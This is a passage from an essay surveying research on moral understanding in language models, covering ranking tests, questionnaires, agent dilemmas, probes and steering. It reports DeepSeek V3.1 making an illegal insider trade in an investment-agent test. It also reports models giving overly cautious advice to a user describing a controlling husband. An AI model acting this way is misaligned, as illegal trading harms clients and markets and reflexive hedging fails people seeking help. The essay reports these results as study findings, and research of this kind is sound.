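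The order of the two sentences clearly helped determine the models' choices. Reversing it changed a model's ranking, or the way its choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Many of these changes may have been small, since swapping two neighbouring values makes a new ranking. But in one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad. The sentences were the same and nobody had expressed an opinion that Grok could flatter, so this looks more like a failure to respond to the wrongs themselves than flattery.

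The researchers also averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 groups, which hid all this. After averaging, four of the five models had a neat ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any of the 12 groups. Most people in an earlier study by Michel Regenwetter and colleagues also ranked physical harm as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad, so anyone who saw only the averages might have thought the models shared a human scale of values.

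That study found that people's moral choices were generally transitive, although Wasson and colleagues point out that order and wording affect people too. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The test left out Anthropic's Claude models because their token probabilities aren't available.

### Questionnaires and advice

A simpler method is to ask a model what it values. Psychologists do this with people through the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks, for instance, how far they agree that "It can never be right to kill a human being." Such a test has to be reliable (its results are consistent) and valid (it measures what it claims to). *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a continuing debate about whether these tests find stable patterns in models or only sophisticated mimicry.

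Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models this questionnaire and two others, on sexism and racism. When they rephrased the questions, most models were about as consistent as 150 Americans who took the same tests. But many models changed their answers when the options were reversed to run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", a change that makes little difference to people. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, kept only 19 per cent of its answers about sexism. It was probably choosing answers by their number or position in the list, so its answers reveal hardly anything about sexism.

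The researchers then asked the models for advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work to a manager. GPT-4o rated how far the advice favoured each of the questionnaire's five values: care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. The models' questionnaire scores for these values correlated only weakly or negatively with the ratings of their advice. The comparison included only 16 models, so a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance. The results don't rule out a modest link, but they give no reason to rely on the questionnaire.

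The sexism test was misleading. Gemini 2.5 Flash got a low score for sexism but wrote reference letters that praised women for being warm and generous, a stereotype that can count against them when they apply for jobs. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about women trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. Earlier studies, though, have linked people's scores on such tests to their behaviour. People can also give socially acceptable answers to a questionnaire, but developers train models to give them.

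### Knowing the rules of chess

Broersen (2025) argues in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots* that the gap between what chatbots can tell us and how they behave is much deeper. A chatbot can list the rules of chess perfectly and then make an illegal move in the middle of a good game. He says it learned to state the rules from texts about chess and to play from records of games, and that nothing connects the two. Similarly, it may explain why cruel remarks are wrong without using that explanation to decide what to say. Training on raters' preferences doesn't help, in his view, because it doesn't give the model the raters' reasons.

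He supports this with a thought experiment about books that describe the rules of chess wrongly but contain only games played by the correct rules. A model trained on them would state the wrong rules but play by the correct ones, and nothing in its training would reveal the conflict. He concludes that when an ordinary chatbot's conduct fits its knowledge, this is only because the people who wrote its training texts mostly acted on what they knew.

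The thought experiment shows that predicting text doesn't guarantee a connection, but it doesn't show that training on ordinary texts never produces one. In ordinary books, the stated rules help to predict the next move, so training could reward a model for using them. Broersen also concedes in a footnote that a chatbot acts on instructions in its prompt. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering may be able to act on principles it has recalled in a similar way, although one would have to check that the reasoning affects the answer.

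People also fail to act on what they know. In John Darley and Daniel Batson's *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), trainee priests and ministers on their way to give a short talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. Most of those in a hurry didn't stop, and it made no clear difference whether their talk was about the parable of the Good Samaritan. Broersen replies that people caught in a contradiction reflect on it and change their behaviour or their beliefs, whereas a chatbot apologises and often makes the same mistake again. This overstates how often people change, since many offer an excuse and carry on. But a person can learn from being caught, while a chatbot's parameters normally stay the same after a conversation.

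### "Start making an exit plan"

van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, compared models' advice with the top-voted comments on 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum about relationships. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and timed her trips to the shop. The top comment called this controlling and told her to plan her exit. GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

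The four models, all fairly cheap, mentioned "red flags" about as often as the commenters did, but they talked less about leaving. On a measure based on words for leaving and staying, the commenters scored 0.58 and the models between 0.20 and 0.40. Missing the harm does not explain this gap, because in the 891 cases where all four models had classified the post as describing harm, they still averaged only 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the commenters.

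The gap was largest on 153 posts where at least 70 per cent of the comments favoured leaving. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because van Nuenen chose those posts for their high share of comments in favour of leaving, which itself creates some of the gap. He also stresses that the forum rewards blunt advice and isn't a standard of good advice. An adviser who has heard only one side has some reason to be careful.

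Still, a model that describes a husband as controlling and then recommends seeing his point of view resembles Dishaw's hedge fund manager, who can explain why his plan is wrong but doesn't count that as a reason against it. To see whether the models could advise differently, van Nuenen told them to reply as a commenter on the forum would. The gap in recommendations to leave shrank by 38 per cent, which suggests that much of the original caution was stylistic, perhaps a result of safety training. DeepSeek replied "DUMP HER", but GPT-4.1-nano kept hedging, so excessive politeness may not fully explain its caution.

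### Leaks, pensions and privacy

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* tested nine models as agents that had to take or decline a single action, rather than give advice, in three scripted situations. In one, a chemical leak is getting worse and an engineer asks for a shutdown, but the agent has been told to wait for a manager's approval. In another, the agent can recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer asks a finance company how it uses personal data, and the agent can answer or just send a link to the privacy policy.

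*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* doesn't say which action is right. It scores each model on four conditions that any coherent set of values should meet, with 1 as the best score on each:

- Stability: rewording the situation shouldn't change how often the model acts.
- Monotonicity: as the stakes rise, this rate may go up or down but shouldn't zigzag.
- Decisiveness: the model shouldn't act in about half of identical runs. If it acts in a share p of them, its score is 1 − 4p(1 − p), so 50 per cent scores 0 and 90 per cent scores 0.64.
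- Pareto viability: if everyone involved wants the same option and the rules allow it, the model should choose it. Always choosing it scores 1, choosing it half the time scores 0, and never choosing it scores −1.

The overall score is the fourth root of the product of these scores. Negative scores count as 0, so a model that scores 0 or less on any condition gets 0 overall. The researchers wrote each situation in five wordings at five levels of seriousness and ran each combination 100 times. The table shows the overall scores of five of the models and the largest change in how often each one acted when only the wording changed.

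| Model | Leak | Privacy | Upgrade | Largest change from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 88 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 99 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 73 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 77 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 97 points |

A change of 99 points means that the model almost always acted under one wording and almost never under another, which can't be noise. A person who behaved like this would seem to be responding to the words rather than the situation. But both options were defensible, so the models may have been close to indifferent and easily swayed by the wording, as with the quarrels on Reddit. That is especially plausible for the privacy question, where little was at stake and six of the nine models chose each option about half the time.

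The models responded much better to changes that mattered. Only 5 of the 27 scores for monotonicity were below 0.9. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96 per cent of runs when it cost very little, but in 2 per cent when it cost half the customer's monthly pension. A model that responded only to surface features would probably not show this pattern.

The same model's behaviour in the privacy case is better evidence that it doesn't grasp moral properties. It always disclosed the details of the company's data policy, and often still did so after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. Noise doesn't explain this persistence, and politeness would have favoured sending the link. The model was following a rule about openness when this no longer helped anyone. Some smaller models did very well on the leak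 case by doing what the engineer asked however serious the leak was, so a model can score almost perfectly without understanding why leaks matter.

Some models behave consistently when an act is more clearly wrong. The researchers also ran an existing test in which an agent managing investments can trade illegally on inside information, and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. DeepSeek V3.1 made the illegal trade in 5 per cent of runs at the lowest temperature and 53 per cent at a higher one. GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet refused in all 300 runs at each temperature. But the test was already public, so these two models may have learned to refuse in that particular scenario.

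## What do models represent internally when they judge an act wrong?

A model that refuses an illegal trade every time may have learned something about wrongdoing, or it may have learned only the answer to a well-known test. Researchers who have a copy of the model can look for evidence in the calculations that lead to its answer, which they can examine in far more detail than anyone can examine Nina.

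### Reading a property from the numbers

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. OLMo-2 1B, a small model from the research institute Ai2, has 16 layers, each producing 2,048 numbers per token. Usually no single number stands for "wrong" or "truck", so researchers treat the list as a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions and look for a direction that corresponds to a property. The further a point lies in that direction, the more strongly the model represents the property.

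A probe is a simple classifier for finding such a direction. A researcher runs some sentences about cruelty and some neutral ones through the model and records the activations. If h is the list for one sentence, the probe computes:

score = w · h + b

This means multiplying each number in h by its weight in the list w, then adding up the results and a constant b. Training adjusts w and b until the sentences about cruelty score above zero and the neutral ones score below it, and the trained weights give the direction.

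A probe with 2,048 weights can almost always sort 64 training sentences, even if the labels are random, so only its accuracy on new sentences is informative. High accuracy there shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A probe could probably read the truck's colour from the activations too, even if the colour doesn't affect the model's verdict on Mia.

### Changing the numbers

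To test whether a model uses the information, researchers can change its activations and see whether the output changes. This method, called steering, replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α scales the change. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a well-known example. Researchers found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge and fixed its strength at ten times its usual maximum. When they asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

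If pushing a model's activations in a direction changes its verdict in the way the direction's label predicts, the direction can influence the verdict. A hard enough push in any direction may disturb the model, so researchers should also try random directions. Pushing this way doesn't show that the model ordinarily relies on the direction. To test that, researchers can remove the direction and see whether the verdict changes.

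### Directions for moral concerns

The search for moral directions began with simpler models. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2022) found a "moral direction" in BERT, a 2018 language model. They scored actions along this direction and compared the scores with people's yes-or-no answers about whether one should do them. They acknowledged that the answers depended on the participants' backgrounds and that the scores depended on BERT's training texts. The comparison could therefore show whether the scores agreed with those people's answers, but not whether either was correct.

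In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for separate directions in models' activations for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They used seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each before and after its training as a chatbot. Each concern had about 200 one-sentence scenarios, such as a man snickering at a cancer patient, and about 200 other scenarios described breaches of convention. To get a direction for care, they subtracted the average activations for the breaches of convention from the average for the care scenarios. This is roughly Turiel's distinction between moral offences, such as hitting, and conventional ones, such as wearing pyjamas to school, but it is found in activations instead of answers.

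The researchers tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In all seven models without chatbot training, each direction tended to score posts about its own concern higher than non-moral posts. The directions must therefore come from pre-training, though chatbot training strengthened some and weakened others. But they separated the posts poorly. In the typical model, the loyalty direction scored a post about loyalty higher than a non-moral post only about 56 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The best model averaged 66 per cent across the five concerns. These figures come from the layer where each direction worked best.

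Steering gave clearer results. Yu and colleagues pushed the models' activations along each direction while the models answered a newer version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, pushing one way steadily raised the score for that concern and pushing the other way lowered it, though the researchers had again chosen the layer that responded best. This is good evidence that the directions can influence what models output about morality. It is weaker evidence about verdicts on particular acts, since Jung and colleagues found that models' scores on the earlier version hardly predicted their advice.

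To see what the directions consisted of, Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were specific, such as one for physical suffering and another for emotional distress. But GPT-5.1, with human checking, also assigned a feature for descriptions of low-calorie food to care and one for the quality of medical studies to fairness. The directions may therefore partly track topics, so a story about a nurse giving a crying child an injection might score high on care even though the nurse does nothing wrong.

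### One alarm or six?

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, tested whether a model has more than a single internal signal that a text is about morality. Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes on OLMo-2 1B, one for each of the five concerns and one for liberty. Each was trained on 32 pairs of one moral and one neutral sentence, and nearly always sorted new sentences correctly.

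The average angle between the six directions was about 75 degrees (a cosine of 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). The directions would be almost the same if the model had only one general signal for wrongness, and at right angles if it represented the concerns as unrelated. The model therefore distinguishes the concerns but also represents something they have in common. Two larger models from the same family gave similar results.

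Reblitz-Richardson argues that the common part is specific to morality, because six non-moral directions, including ones for tense, sentiment and grammaticality, were almost exactly at right angles to one another. The comparison isn't quite fair, because tense has little to do with sentiment, whereas cruelty and unfairness are related. Directions for six kinds of illness might have as much in common as those for six kinds of moral concern. The common part could also be emotional charge, which Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges the study didn't rule out.

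The probes also got 15 or 16 of the 16 test sentences right for every concern at the first layer. A model has done little to combine the words at that point, so the probes may have classified many of the sentences by their vocabulary.

The study also examined dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's agony. The direction for each kind of dilemma overlapped more with the directions for the two concerns in conflict than with those for other concerns. The two concerns contributed about equally, which Reblitz-Richardson takes as a sign that the model represents the conflict rather than a verdict on it. But a text that merely mentions both concerns could produce the same pattern. The probes only had to distinguish dilemmas from neutral sentences, so the experiment did not require the model to reach a verdict.

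### Wrong, or called wrong?

The directions found in the two 2026 studies correspond to kinds of moral concern, and their labels come from human raters or from a theory of what people care about. Neither study shows that a model represents wrongness, and Yu and colleagues say their results aren't claims about which morality is correct. Even a direction that separated wrong acts from permissible ones could correspond to what people call wrong, because in ordinary examples the wrong acts are nearly always the ones people call wrong.

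A model may represent wrongness itself, and not only what people call wrong. On one account that Beckmann and Queloz discuss, an internal state gets its function from the effects for which training selected it, and so can be correct or mistaken. Pre-training selects states that help to predict what people write. One such state seems to represent the Golden Gate Bridge and not people's opinions about it, presumably because what people write about the bridge depends largely on the bridge. If people often recognise wrong acts, as Williamson thinks, what they write about wrongness may similarly depend on wrongness. The comparison is weakest where their writing depends more on prejudice.

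To separate the two possibilities, a researcher needs cases where common opinion differs from the best-supported verdict. A simple test could use four stories about the truck. In two, Ben is still playing with it, and in the other two he has finished. In one story of each pair, everyone at the nursery approves of what Mia did, and in the other everyone disapproves. The researcher would find a direction that separates other, uncontroversial wrongs from harmless acts, and check whether the stories' scores along it depend on what Ben was doing or on what people at the nursery think. Removing the direction would show whether the model's verdict relied on it.

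Success on this test would not prove much, because most people outside the nursery condemn snatching, and the model was trained on their writing. A harder test needs a model whose training texts were mostly written by people on the wrong side, such as the one trained on English published before 1931. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, whom the state had classed as "feeble-minded", and many respected people approved of such laws. The researcher could find the direction using thefts and assaults, which people judged then much as they do now, and then give the model a description of Buck's case that contains no moral words. If the case scored like an assault while the model's written verdict was approval, the model would be representing something other than the majority's opinion.

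The researcher would have to rule out other explanations. A forced operation is frightening, so the test should include an equally frightening operation that the patient needed and wanted. Some people, including many Catholics, opposed sterilisation at the time, and the direction might be tracking what they wrote. A second probe, trained to predict how many writers would have objected, would help show whether the first was tracking anything beyond such objections.

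Neither Yu and colleagues nor Reblitz-Richardson ran a test of this kind. Kenneth Li and colleagues did something similar for facts in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), using questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. Steering Alpaca, a small chatbot, raised its share of truthful answers from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. This suggests that a model can represent a truth that its usual answers don't reflect. However, the researchers used an answer key to find the directions for steering, and in ethics someone would first have to defend the answers in such a key.

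### Morality "in concept"

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, allow for much less difference between what is wrong and what people call wrong. They think values are social objects. On their view, a society makes fairness what it is by connecting it, over a long history, with effort, reward, impartiality and much else, and a concept consists of such connections. Writing records many of these connections, so they conclude that a model that learns to predict text also learns them, and grasps morality "in concept" even before any training on moral preferences.

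They don't mean the model's verdicts are right. It has learned the connections made by slave-owners as well as those made by abolitionists, and later training removes some in favour of the developers' values. If a model like Delphi classed helping a friend to spread fake news as acceptable, Pock and colleagues would consider whether this reflected an existing moral outlook before calling it an error.

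Pock and colleagues admit that models may learn from unrepresentative texts and miss cultures whose traditions are mostly oral. They also call society unjust, which is harder to fit with their theory. If a society's own connections determine what justice is, a moral realist will ask what makes that society unjust. Pock and colleagues could answer that every society contradicts itself, and that what Douglass wrote about slavery is as much a part of the concept of justice as what the slave-owners wrote. That would explain how a model could represent both sides, but it wouldn't explain why Douglass was right.

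Their argument supports the idea that a model can have a rich concept of wrongness, the way Rodogno's blind woman has a concept of red. But a prisoner who knows exactly what other people call wrong might also have such a concept, so having it doesn't show that a model's own verdicts respond to wrongness.

### Three grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz think understanding consists in grasping how things are connected, and distinguish three grades of it in models. One of these, conceptual understanding, requires a single internal feature that unites different descriptions of the same thing. A model with a feature for snatching would recognise the act whether Mia "grabbed" the truck or "pulled it out of his hands", and in Polish as well as English.

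The second grade is understanding the state of the world. The model connects features to represent particular facts and updates these representations as the facts change. For example, it would represent that Ben is playing with the truck, and stop representing this when he goes off to paint.

Principled understanding requires a compact mechanism that connects many facts, so that the model no longer has to remember them separately. Researchers have seen small models memorise their training examples for a long time, then suddenly start getting new ones right, usually while becoming simpler internally. In ethics, one mechanism might produce a model's verdicts on snatching a toy, jumping a queue and taking somebody's seat. If researchers disabled it, all three verdicts should fail, while the verdict on hitting might survive.

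The studies of moral directions provide some evidence of the first grade, for kinds of moral concern. They don't test whether a model keeps track of who is using the truck, or whether one principle explains its verdicts. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that crude shortcuts and more sophisticated mechanisms coexist in the same model. A model might therefore judge the truck case by a principle and a reworded version by a shortcut, which would help explain why rewording a question can change the verdict so much.

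### Mimicry with an inside

Ye and colleagues conclude that the evidence points mainly to sophisticated pattern matching and imitation rather than conceptual understanding. They cite Gabriel Simmons's work on "moral mimicry", in which models adapted their moral justifications to the political identity mentioned in the prompt.

A good mimic also needs internal representations, so the results that Yu and colleagues present as evidence against mere mimicry may be compatible with it. To imitate both a conservative and a liberal, a model has to represent what each tends to say about loyalty and care. Pushing its activations towards loyalty might just make it imitate a more loyal person. The steering experiments offer some support for this reading, because pushing along the moral directions also changed how models described their own politics, in line with known links between moral concerns and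 conservatism. Researchers could test the idea by changing the political identity in the prompt and checking whether the model's internal scores for the act change with its justification. If only the justification changed, the model would be adapting its words to its audience while representing the act in the same way.

Other sceptics accept that models have complex internal processes but doubt that these amount to a moral capacity. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that a system without feelings could in principle have a sense of justice, one of the two capacities that the philosopher John Rawls thinks make someone a person in political life. They don't think current systems have it, partly because Rawls attributes it to people over a complete life, and a running copy of a model may last only minutes. That is a reason to deny that the copy has a sense of justice,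 but the copy could still represent what Mia did as wrong while it is running.
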